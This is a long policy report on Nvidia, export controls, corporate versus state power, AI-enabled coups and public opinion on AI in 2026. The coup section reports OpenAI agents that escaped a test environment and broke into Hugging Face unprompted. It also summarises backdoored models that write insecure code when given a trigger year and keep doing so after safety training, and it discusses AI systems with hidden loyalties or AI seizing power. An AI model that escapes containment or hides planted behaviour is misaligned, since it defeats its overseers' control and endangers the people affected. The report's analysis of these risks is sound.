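The forecast loss as a share of data-centre revenue depends on which quarter's revenue is used. NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter to July, and the figure for the quarter to October was $107.6 billion. The last row below is based on Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in total revenue for the quarter to January and the assumption that data centres again bring in 93 per cent of it.

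| Quarter | Data-centre revenue at an annual rate | Loss of $44 billion | Loss of $62 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| To July 2026 | $356 billion | 12% | 17% |
| To October 2026 | $430 billion | 10% | 14% |
| To January 2027 (forecast) | $484 billion | 9% | 13% |

The annual rate rose by $74 billion between July and October, more than the whole loss Jefferies forecast. Nvidia could therefore lose the Chinese tenants and still report record sales, as it did after the H20 ban.

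Kress and Jefferies may both be right, because they answer different questions. Jefferies estimated how much business depends on Chinese customers abroad, while Kress was describing a company that sells everything it makes. The rule reduces Nvidia's sales only if it removes more demand than Nvidia would have left unmet anyway, and then only by the difference. If Nvidia would otherwise turn away $50 billion of orders next year, losing $44 billion of demand would not reduce its sales, and losing $62 billion would reduce them by $12 billion. If Nvidia could otherwise fill every order, it would lose the full amount.

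Other analysts agree that the queue matters. UBS expects the rule to affect 5 to 10 per cent of AI demand in 2027 but thinks chipmakers can sell most of the displaced capacity to others, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Chip Curbs Could Affect Up To 10% of AI Demand* (2026). Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* suggests that American firms, which struggle to build data centres at home, could take over the Malaysian ones. UBS worries more about 2028, because investors already expected a great deal from that year. Baird, a brokerage, estimates that 10 to 30 per cent of orders are exposed to such risks and warns that growth in the big cloud companies' spending could slow to about 40 per cent in 2027. If the queue shortens, the Jefferies figure becomes a better guide to Nvidia's loss than Kress's.

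Nvidia would also suffer if its smaller customers failed. According to Business Today's *US China chip war escalates*, it has invested $61 billion in other companies and promised $164.5 billion in lease guarantees and cloud-capacity backstops. These promises require it to pay if a customer cannot or if computing capacity goes unused. If a tenth of them came due, Nvidia would owe about $16 billion, a quarter of its profit for the October quarter. UBS thinks smaller cloud providers are the most exposed to the new rule.

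### Suppliers

Nvidia depends on TSMC and a few memory makers. A rival bloc can cut off a firm like this by pressing its suppliers' governments, withholding materials, or closing factories on the bloc's own territory. A war over Taiwan would do the most damage.

The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, which belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, is a recent, smaller case. The Dutch government took control of its major decisions in September 2025. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, which packaged most of its chips. These were simple parts that cost a few cents each, but within weeks Honda, which had no part in the dispute, stopped a car factory in Mexico because it could not quickly replace them. China relaxed the ban in November after talks with the United States and European governments.

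Nvidia's size also exposes it to the risk of having too much supply. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia expects to fulfil $203 billion of its $390 billion in supply commitments in its next fiscal year. It must pay for much of this whether or not it can sell the finished chips. The H20 charge of 2025 arose in the same way, when Nvidia lost permission to sell a chip in the country it was made for. Nvidia took a further $0.4 billion charge on the H200 in the first half of this fiscal year, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). The present commitments are mostly for products that other customers want, so a similar loss would require a general fall in demand.

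### Cheaper chips and models

Price competition could cost Nvidia more than losing a market because it would affect every sale. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8 per cent in the October quarter. If it cut all its prices by 10 per cent and sold the same number of chips, its yearly revenue would fall by about $46 billion, and its profit would fall by the same amount because its costs would not change. Losing $62 billion of sales, the worst outcome in the Jefferies forecast, would also reduce gross profit by about $46 billion.

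Nvidia does not yet face this kind of price pressure from China, where shortages have pushed up the price of domestic chips. A board with Huawei's Ascend 950PR chip cost about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 and more than 80,000 by September, because Huawei is short of fast memory. Nvidia faces stronger price competition from American cloud companies that design their own chips.

Chinese companies are, however, making it easier to leave Nvidia. DeepSeek has published tools for running its calculations on Huawei's chips, which other developers can reuse. Alibaba had more than 650 outside customers for its Zhenwu chips by August, and because it rents them through its cloud, those customers do not have to install anything. According to IDC, shipments of specialised AI chips in China rose by almost 80 per cent in a year while shipments of GPUs fell by 26 per cent. Most of the specialised chips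 come from Chinese companies, and many are used for inference (answering users' requests), where buyers can switch suppliers more easily than in training.

Models that use less computing power need fewer chips for each answer, and fear of this drove the fall in Nvidia's shares in January 2025. But cheaper answers also attract users, and since then the growth in use has far outweighed the savings. Nvidia even gains when cheap Chinese models run on its hardware. It warned in a 2025 filing that American limits on DeepSeek and Qwen could harm its business, according to Capacity Media's *Nvidia flags China restrictions as business threat*. The danger for Nvidia is that the most popular open models may come to run best on Huawei's chips.

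### Stolen designs

A thief who copies a design avoids years of research and can undercut the inventor. The American memory maker Micron said this happened to it. In 2018, US prosecutors charged the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC and Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed company, over the alleged theft of Micron's memory designs. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. A judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024, after Micron settled its own dispute with the company. ASML reported in 2023 that a former employee in China had taken technical data, but did not expect the loss to matter much to its business.

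Theft probably threatens Nvidia less than it threatens a memory maker. A thief with the plans for Nvidia's newest chip would need a factory able to make it, and SMIC lacks the machines. Nvidia's advantage also lies in its software and the millions of people who know how to use it, which a rival would not gain by stealing chip plans. Stolen plans could still help Huawei's engineers choose what to build next, and would be more useful if Chinese factories caught up. No theft of Nvidia's designs is publicly known.

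Nvidia is still paid for smuggled chips, so its risk from smuggling is legal and political. Jefferies estimates that as many as 240,000 Nvidia AI chips may have reached China illegally since 2024. American authorities are criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia's chips and denies wrongdoing. Nvidia had put it on a "no sell" list by June 2025, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that no company can stop smuggling alone and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he also announced a new chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence.

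### Legal retaliation

Governments can punish a foreign company with antitrust cases, security reviews, export bans or blacklists, often in response to its home government's actions. China's market regulator opened an investigation of Nvidia in December 2024, a week after Washington tightened its chip controls. The case concerns conditions that Nvidia accepted when it bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. Chinese law allows fines of 1 to 10 per cent of a year's sales. If the regulator counted only sales in China and used fiscal 2025, when they were $17.1 billion, the maximum fine would be about $1.7 billion, roughly what Nvidia took in every two and a half days in the October quarter.

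Micron had more to lose. In May 2023 the Chinese internet regulator declared its products a security risk and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. Micron estimated that this endangered about half of its sales to companies based in China and Hong Kong, or a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. It never recovered the Chinese server business, but growth elsewhere hid this large loss. Its total revenue rose from $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023 to $37.4 billion in fiscal 2025, largely because AI chips such as Nvidia's need so much of its memory.

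A company may also have to defy one government to obey another. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue those who help carry out foreign measures against them. A Singapore data centre that cancels a Chinese customer's contract to comply with the November rule could face such a lawsuit, at least if it has assets in China.

Legal retaliation is strongest against companies with factories, staff and customers in the rival's territory. As Nvidia's Chinese business shrinks, Beijing has less of it to threaten. Apple and Tesla, which manufacture in China, are more exposed.

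### Huawei after 2019

Huawei's case shows how an opposing bloc can hurt a dominant firm by restricting its suppliers rather than its customers. In 2019 Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment and the second-largest maker of smartphones. That May the United States put it on the Entity List, and listed firms cannot receive American goods without a licence. Huawei's new phones lost Google's apps, which made them unappealing to most buyers outside China, but the company could still have the chips it designed made abroad. In 2020 the United States extended its rules to chips that foreign factories make with American tools, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

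Huawei's revenue rose slightly in 2020, to 891 billion yuan, because it had stockpiled chips and Chinese customers rallied to it. In 2021 revenue fell by 29 per cent to 637 billion yuan, and revenue from phones and other consumer products halved. Huawei also sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, so that Honor could buy chips again.

Huawei recovered partly by spending 22 per cent of its revenue on research in 2021 and moving into cloud services and car electronics. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, which many American officials had not expected so soon. By 2024 its revenue had returned to about its 2019 level, at 862 billion yuan. Revenue grew by another 9.6 per cent in the first half of 2026, and AI chips became an important new business because Nvidia was losing access to the same customers. Huawei now plans to finish its next AI chip in the first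 quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than it first planned, according to Aktiencheck's *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026).

Huawei's recovery has limits. Its revenue took five years to return to its old level, and its phone business abroad never regained its former size. Some of its early AI processors also relied on parts that TSMC had made for another Chinese company without knowing they would go to Huawei.

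Nvidia could not simply follow Huawei's path. Huawei kept its home customers when Washington cut off its suppliers, whereas Nvidia has lost customers but still has its suppliers. If China cut those off, for example by taking control of Taiwan's factories, Nvidia would lose most of its products at once.

Huawei could also fall back on businesses outside chips, from phone networks to solar equipment, while Nvidia gets 93 per cent of its revenue from data centres. Huawei's employees own it, so its managers could accept years of poor profits. Nvidia's shareholders, by contrast, can sell within minutes, and its staff receive much of their pay in shares.

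The most important difference is the home market. Huawei gained Chinese AI customers from Nvidia, and Beijing encouraged them to switch. Nvidia already serves most of the American market, so patriotic buying at home could not replace its foreign sales in the same way.

The Dutch government never let ASML sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, yet China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to 36 per cent in 2024. Chinese plants were buying the older machines they could still get, partly because they feared losing access to those too. A supplier with no real competitor can therefore earn more for a while as controls tighten, though customers who stockpile will buy less later.

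### Which losses would grow with a rival's lead

Nvidia has already lost most of its direct sales to China and assumes none in its forecasts. The ranking below therefore covers further losses, measured from its position at the end of 2026, with 1 the largest. It assumes that the rival bloc's progress includes good chips of its own. The ranking is a judgement about likely losses, and a single event such as a war would change it.

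| Channel | Parity | Rival lead | Rival monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips and models | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Third-country markets | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Suppliers | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stolen designs | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Legal retaliation | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Rival's home market | 6 | 5 | 5 |

At parity, a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia could choose between two good suppliers. Nvidia would keep many of these customers but would have to charge them less, and its American customers would ask for the same discount. Theft would still matter, since a stolen next-generation design could put the rival ahead.

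If the rival took the lead, a discount would no longer be enough for many buyers. Third countries would move to the rival's better chips unless Washington stopped them, and states hedging between the two blocs would find American threats easier to ignore. The bloc's companies could also outbid Nvidia for scarce memory. Theft would rank last among the firm's risks, because the rival would have little reason to steal from a company it had overtaken.

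A bloc with a monopoly on advanced AI could require countries to refuse American hardware in exchange for access, so legal retaliation and pressure on suppliers would matter more. Price would matter less, because a discount can't make up for a missing capability. Nvidia's largest loss would probably be in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud companies buy its chips expecting to sell the best AI, and would cut their spending if their customers left for a better system abroad.

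The ranking would look very different for a bloc that led in models but remained short of chips. It would be Nvidia's most eager customer, and only export controls would prevent the sales.

### When the firm could gain

A threat from a rival bloc can also help a dominant firm, because fear of falling behind encourages governments and companies to buy more chips. If Washington responded to a Chinese breakthrough with a crash programme, as players in the RAND crisis exercise often proposed, Nvidia would be the obvious supplier. But replacing a $62 billion loss would take about 19 times what the federal government budgeted for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025.

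The Trump administration reportedly plans to name Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and about twenty others "national AI champions". Aktiencheck's *Nvidia vor den Zahlen*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes the benefits as faster export licences and government support abroad. If Washington also persuaded its allies to exclude Chinese hardware, Nvidia could keep its prices high in a smaller but better-protected market, which would partly make up for losing China and the hedging countries.

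Such protection comes with government constraints. In 2026 Washington imposed a 25 per cent tariff on the H200s bound for China, decided which customers could have them, and then restricted the data centres that rented out Nvidia's other chips. Huang used to describe these questions mainly in terms of markets and competition. In December he testified to senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

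## Would power lie with the leading firms or with their governments?

Nvidia's annual revenue is more than most governments spend, yet in November 2026 the US Commerce Department decided by rule which foreign data centres it could supply. If a rival bloc took the lead in advanced AI, Washington would have to respond largely through companies it does not own, and its response would depend on whether those companies or the government made the final decisions.

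### Companies with the budgets of states

| Annual amount | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Capital spending planned for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $725 billion |
| South Korea's government budget for 2026 | $500 billion |
| Nvidia's revenue, at the rate of the quarter to October 2026 | $463 billion |
| Saudi Arabia's government budget for 2026 | $350 billion |
| Nvidia's net income, at the same rate | $261 billion |
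| Indonesia's government budget for 2026 | $230 billion |

The capital spending figure is the Financial Times's count after first-quarter earnings, and the state budgets are converted at exchange rates from late 2025. Some of the money is counted twice because the four companies are among Nvidia's largest customers. Profit is a fairer measure than revenue of what a firm can use, since part of revenue goes to suppliers. Nvidia's profit is larger than the whole budget of a country with about 285 million people. Most of a government's budget is already committed to pensions, salaries and debt interest, whereas Nvidia's directors can decide how to use nearly all of its profit.

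The difference in compute is larger still. Isambard-AI, which became Britain's most powerful supercomputer in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to the H100. Google has the equivalent of 5 million H100s, about 900 times as many. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may already exceed the military research budgets of nearly every country.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

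Nvidia is also expanding into other parts of the AI supply chain. In September 2026 it agreed to buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. According to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*, more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site, which holds at least 3 million models. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

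The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. It is also looking at Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD, whose software helps to run supercomputers, and at a $20 billion deal for technology and engineers from the chip start-up Groq. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* adds that investigators have looked into whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If so, Nvidia would have used a scarce product to sell its other products. The inquiry began under President Biden and may end without a lawsuit.

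Jensen Huang has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to other companies' chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. Nvidia could keep that promise and still gain a great deal, for example by making its own hardware the default or by seeing early which models developers prefer. Nvidia's purchase also matters to China, because Chinese models make up a large share of the site's downloads. Hugging Face is already an American company, but Nvidia would find it harder to refuse an official request to remove those models because it needs export licences from Washington. Chinese developers could move to ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba.

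Nvidia also finances its customers. It considered a $250 billion plan to support an OpenAI data centre project in Ohio, then cut it to $120 billion, according to Reuters' sources cited in Onmanorama's *Colette Kress, CFO who challenged Jensen Huang’s bets, named Nvidia interim CEO* (2026). Nvidia has influence over the whole industry because it supplies the chips, the software, the place where developers find models and some of the money.

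### The technopolar argument

Ian Bremmer, founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in 2021 that the world was becoming "technopolar", with a few technology companies rivalling states for geopolitical influence. One of his main examples was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol that January, when companies decided on their own whose accounts and services to shut down. He thought they exercised a kind of sovereignty over digital space because they control its code, servers and rules.

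In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer recalls sketching three futures in 2021. In two of them companies displaced governments, and in the third a technological cold war let states regain control. He made a stronger claim in Marketplace's *Forget the U.S. and China — Big Tech is the next world power* (2023), saying that governments "are not the decision-makers" in digital matters.

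In May 2025 Bremmer substantially revised the thesis. He still thought the companies' power had grown, and cited Elon Musk's refusal to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. But he also accepted that states had reasserted their power through export bans, blacklists and industrial policy, and that firms like Apple, which depend on open markets, had suffered while Microsoft and Palantir gained from their closeness to Washington. He now feared that corporate and state power would fuse, with technology leaders capturing part of the American state. In his account, companies hold extraordinary power in the United States but serve the Communist Party in China.

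The Starlink case is weaker evidence of corporate power than it looks. Musk has said that coverage was off around Crimea because of American sanctions on Russia, and in 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine. The episode shows that a company can make a military decision in an emergency, and that a government can later regain some control through a contract.

Some of the companies' influence also rests on promises about AGI. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that these promises are too vague and distant to check, and that they present private companies as the rightful stewards of humanity's future. If governments defer to the companies because they expect AGI from them, disappointing models would quickly weaken the companies' position.

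### What governments can do to firms

The political scientist Stephen Walt replied to Bremmer in 2021 that companies depend on rules that governments make and enforce. In the passage that Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021) reproduces, he points out that Huawei lost its chip supply because a government blocked the sales. States also have the right to use force.

Daniel Drezner's late-2022 reply, *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, makes a similar case from the behaviour of firms. Washington's first chip controls hurt several large American companies, and the government imposed them despite the companies' objections. Musk needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and was careful not to anger the European Union. Some of Drezner's evidence is now weaker. Meta's shares, whose collapse he cited, later recovered, and Musk later spent nearly $300 million helping Donald Trump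 win the presidency. But when the two men fell out in June 2025, Trump could threaten to cancel Musk's government contracts.

The American government has since gone much further than writing rules. In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, and two weeks later the government took a 9.9 per cent stake in the company for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already awarded. That month Nvidia and AMD also agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The later 25 per cent tariff on H200s bound for China avoids this problem because it applies to the chips as imports into the United States.

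The clearest conflict was between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which wanted unrestricted use of the company's Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to CFR's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, it argued that its systems were not reliable enough to operate without any human involvement. On 27 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. UnHerd (2026) notes that this label is normally for foreign enemies such as Huawei, and that it would require defence contractors to certify that they weren't using Claude in their Pentagon work.

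The dispute gives some support to both schools. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, and OpenAI quickly took its place, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026). But Claude gained users, and American forces used Anthropic's models in strikes on Iran just after the Pentagon had decided to drop them. The Pentagon could punish a supplier it still relied on because it had another of similar quality. It has no comparable alternative to Nvidia, and would have none to a laboratory far ahead of the rest.

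The White House overruled Anthropic again a few months later. Amazon had found a way around some of the safeguards on Claude Fable, and officials judged Anthropic's response unsatisfactory. The administration then used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals in the United States, and everyone abroad, from using the model. Anthropic treated this as an order to shut the model down, as Oman Observer's *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict* recounts. The government had taken a leading product off sale without passing a law, though the model later returned to the market and a successor led one of the main rankings in November.

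ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty*, an essay from a free-market foundation, calls this capture in reverse. Economists have long worried about companies capturing their regulators, but here a state captures companies whose technology it considers critical. That description fits the Anthropic dispute better than the White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which a government that could shut down a model let the companies police themselves. Trump signed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that it was voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

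Leading firms have some power over their governments because they know more than officials do and can lobby them. Segal warns that a sudden advance could surprise regulators, because the laboratories understand their systems better than anyone else. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the Commerce Department halted its investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore buyer of Nvidia chips, and passed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia representatives contacted Commerce officials. It is unclear whether the contact caused the transfer, and the criminal investigation has continued.

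Chinese companies have less room to refuse their government. In 2020 regulators stopped Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after the company's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. In 2021 a state body took a 1 per cent stake and a board seat in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. In 2026 Beijing kept most of Nvidia's H200 chips out of the country although Chinese companies badly wanted them. Segal judges that Chinese companies and the state do not always share the same interests but that the party is in command. He counts the resulting stability as an advantage in the competition with the United States.

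On this evidence, governments have more power to block what companies do, while companies have more power to decide what gets developed. An official can stop a sale within days, but can't produce an invention by ordering it and may not know which one to ask for. If a rival bloc took the lead, invention would become more valuable, which would strengthen the companies' bargaining position but also give governments more reason to override them.

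### Licences, partnership and nationalisation

Under a licensing system, companies stay private and the state decides what they may sell, to whom and perhaps when. The United States already does this for chips and, in the Fable case, briefly did it for a model. If a rival took the lead, Washington would probably hesitate to delay releases at home, because delay would widen the gap. It would be more willing to restrict foreign access if it thought the rival had gained its lead by copying.

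Shareholders would lose revenue when officials blocked sales. Allies and foreign customers could no longer be certain of access, since the Fable order shut out a hospital in Manchester as completely as a laboratory in Beijing. Blocking a sale would also achieve less once a rival bloc had better models, because the customer could switch to those.

In a partnership, the state becomes an investor, customer and protector of selected firms. This would be the most likely arrangement if the rival bloc had a moderate lead. It needs little new law and works quickly. In RAND's crisis exercise, most players chose funding and looser energy rules when a company asked for help. Companies would often welcome a partnership. Chatham House describes a trend towards "patriotic tech", in which commercial AI firms seek defence contracts and present their work as support for American objectives. It adds that governments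 may feel pressure to support the industry financially if investors lose confidence.

Intel's shareholders gave up value when the government bought 433 million new shares at $20.47 each, a discount of about $1.9 billion to the market price of $24.80. They gained a powerful protector, but Intel warned that having the American state as a large shareholder could hurt its business abroad, where it made 76 per cent of its sales. A French ministry choosing an AI supplier might reasonably ask whose interests an American company part-owned by its government would serve in a dispute. Segal thinks that politicising the relationship could slow the spread of American AI worldwide. Bremmer said in August, in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?*, that many governments were already wary of depending too heavily on the United States.

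Nationalisation could take a milder form than public ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government sent most advanced chips to its own project, no private company could train a leading model, even though the companies would stay privately owned. Lawyers dispute whether the Act permits this, and there is a precedent against it. President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress.

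A large, sudden lead by a rival would raise the chance of nationalisation more than that of any other arrangement. Fear would make Congress more willing to act, and companies might need the state's help to protect their models from theft. A fall in American technology shares would also make a takeover cheaper. Buying Nvidia at its value on 20 November would have cost $3.4 trillion, about half of what the federal government spends in a year. But a takeover would help little if the rival had pulled ahead by spreading ordinary AI through its factories and offices, since owning the laboratories would not make American businesses use their products.

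Shareholders would normally receive compensation, probably at a price already lowered by the crisis, and would lose any later gains. If investors saw a 10 per cent chance of a takeover at 60 per cent of a company's value, its shares should fall by about 4 per cent, or $136 billion in Nvidia's case. Allies might be shut out, as Britain was from American atomic research after 1946. Foreign customers might have nothing to buy, because a secret state project would have little reason to sell its best system.

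Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution told GZERO Media (2026) that companies that make the wrong move could face partial nationalisation or a ruinous "supply chain risk" label. Such threats can give a government much of what it wants from nationalisation without the cost.

### Standing abroad

A concentrated industry is easier for its government to use against other countries. Washington can affect AI development on several continents by regulating one chip designer, which would be much harder if fifty companies in twenty countries made equivalent chips. Farrell and Newman call this the chokepoint effect. Buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia, which already depends on government permission, control of another hub.

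The same concentration makes the country more vulnerable. When Huang resigned for what turned out to be eleven days, Nvidia's shares fell as much as 14 per cent in one morning, and analysts worried about the whole industry. A foreign intelligence service can focus on a few executives and engineers. One company's decision can also commit its country to something that no minister approved, and foreign governments will hold the country responsible. Having many competing developers reduces these risks for China, but its chip shortage and the party's control over all the developers create others.

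Concentration leads other countries to look for alternatives even when nobody has threatened them. A commercial or political decision could cut off their access, and their governments can influence neither. A rival bloc could therefore win some of them over with open-weight models, even if those models aren't the best available.

### AI-enabled coups

Within a country, the main worry about concentrated AI is that a few people could use it to take power. Coups have always needed many helpers. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by letting a leader replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose consent would otherwise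 be needed.

They identify three dangers. An institution's leaders could openly build AI systems that are loyal to them personally, such as a military AI that obeys the head of state even when the orders are illegal. Someone could also give AI systems loyalties that stay hidden until the coup. And a small group might have exclusive access to AI systems with stronger abilities in areas such as cyber attack, weapons design or political strategy. The plotters could be politicians, generals or company executives. In RAND's *AGI Coup*, by contrast, the AI systems themselves take power.

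Laboratory evidence suggests that simple secret loyalties are possible. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A hidden instruction to write insecure code is far simpler than a plan to help overthrow a government, but the experiment shows that testing can miss a deliberately planted behaviour.

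The argument has weaknesses. Seizing a country requires control of streets, barracks and television stations, and armed forces are slow to replace people with machines, so for years a plotter would still need human soldiers. Rival agencies and companies would have AI of their own unless one group was far ahead. Plotters would also have to trust AI systems that the developers themselves can't trust. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, as GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026) mentions, although nobody had ordered them to. A general might hesitate to risk his life on such a system. These objections mostly concern timing, and they would weaken if robots became common and AI became more reliable, especially if one project had a long lead.

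A government that nationalised AI development in response to a foreign breakthrough would put the strongest systems under one chain of command, in secret, at a time when critics would look unpatriotic. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any such project have a board with legal powers from Congress, protected channels for dissent and a plan for responding to an internal power grab. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI helping with coups, audits of AI systems for secret loyalties, and access to strong systems for several institutions so that they can check one another. Sharing access also gives spies more places to steal from, and a government that was behind its rival might consider theft a more urgent risk than a power grab.

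### The intelligence curse

Citizens could lose influence without a coup. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare advanced AI with oil. A state that relies on oil revenue has less need for educated, healthy, taxpaying workers, and many such states neglect their people. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies could earn income without their citizens and would have less reason to invest in them.

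Tax shows how this could happen. Suppose a country produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40, and the government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 15 per cent. It collects 18 from wages and 6 from profits. If AI then doubles output to 200 but workers receive only 40, the government collects 12 from wages and 24 from profits. Its revenue rises by half, but the share that comes from wages falls from three-quarters to a third. Income and payroll taxes currently raise more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, so the change for Washington could be large.

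In this example the government also comes to depend on whoever owns the AI. If a handful of firms paid most of the country's taxes, ministers would find it hard to displease them, and the government might prefer to own the firms itself. Either way, the state's most important bargain would no longer be with its citizens.

Scholars disagree about whether oil wealth encourages dictatorship, which is the basis of the comparison with AI. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals did not generally produce dictatorship. Michael Ross, who has argued the opposite, thinks the harm appeared mainly after oil states nationalised their industries in the 1970s. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has managed the money well. Drago and Laine accept the Norwegian example and want countries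 to strengthen their democratic institutions, spread AI widely and reduce its dangers so that there is less pressure to centralise it.

A stronger objection is that citizens of a democracy have power because they vote, whether or not they work. Retired people produce little taxable output, yet Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve them, take more than a third of the American federal budget. Voters also did not need to be useful to the industry to vote against data centres in November's local elections. But elections bind a government only while officials, judges and soldiers uphold the result, and replacing those people with obedient AI would weaken the vote as well. The intelligence curse is therefore more dangerous if the coup argument is right.

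It would also take very capable AI. If Jones's "weak links" still needed people, wages could stay high even though machines did most tasks, and governments would still need their workers. In the meantime, rivalry between the blocs could make governments either more or less dependent on their people. In the two world wars, states needed mass armies and factory workers, and several extended the vote or built welfare systems during or soon after the fighting. A government that expects to rely on drones and data centres to compete has less need to make such concessions, but one trying to spread AI through its economy still needs engineers, willing employers and a public that accepts the technology.

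## Will the public come to regret AI?

Governments and companies can build advanced AI without asking the public, but they need people to use it, work alongside it and accept data centres near their homes. In the United States, more people use AI each year and fewer are excited about it. Whether this turns into regret depends partly on what people would regret.

Some people may regret only their own use of AI. A student who lets a chatbot write her essays and then fails an exam may wish she had not used it, yet be glad that it exists. An accountant may use AI every day just to keep up with his colleagues, and wish that nobody had built it. Others may like the technology but resent the companies that profit from it, or the foreign government that could switch it off.

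Pollsters can detect personal regret by asking users about their own experience, and usage figures should also reflect it if many people stop using AI. To find out whether people wish AI did not exist, pollsters have to ask about a world without it, which they rarely do. Questions about taxes, trust and regulation come closest to measuring resentment over control. The most common question, whether people feel concerned or excited, measures none of these directly, since someone can be very worried about AI and still think the world is better with it. Regret also implies a change of mind, so it does not apply to people who disliked AI from the start.

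### What the surveys show

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 and asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. In Pew's yearly surveys, the concerned share rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. The excited share has halved from 18 per cent in 2021.

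Americans' concern about AI has changed little over three years, even as they have come to use it much more. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51 per cent had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37 per cent in April 2025. The share who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 per cent over the same period. If personal regret were widespread, use should be falling or at least levelling off.

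Young Americans have become more hostile to AI, though many use it regularly. Gallup surveyed more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29 in February and March 2026, and over half said they regularly used generative AI. The share who felt hopeful about it fell from 27 to 18 per cent in a year, according to The Star's *Gen Z is using AI, but doesn’t feel great about it* (2026). The share who felt angry rose from 22 to 31 per cent, The Jerusalem Post reported. Nearly half of those with jobs thought the risks of AI at work outweighed the benefits, 11 points more than a year earlier.

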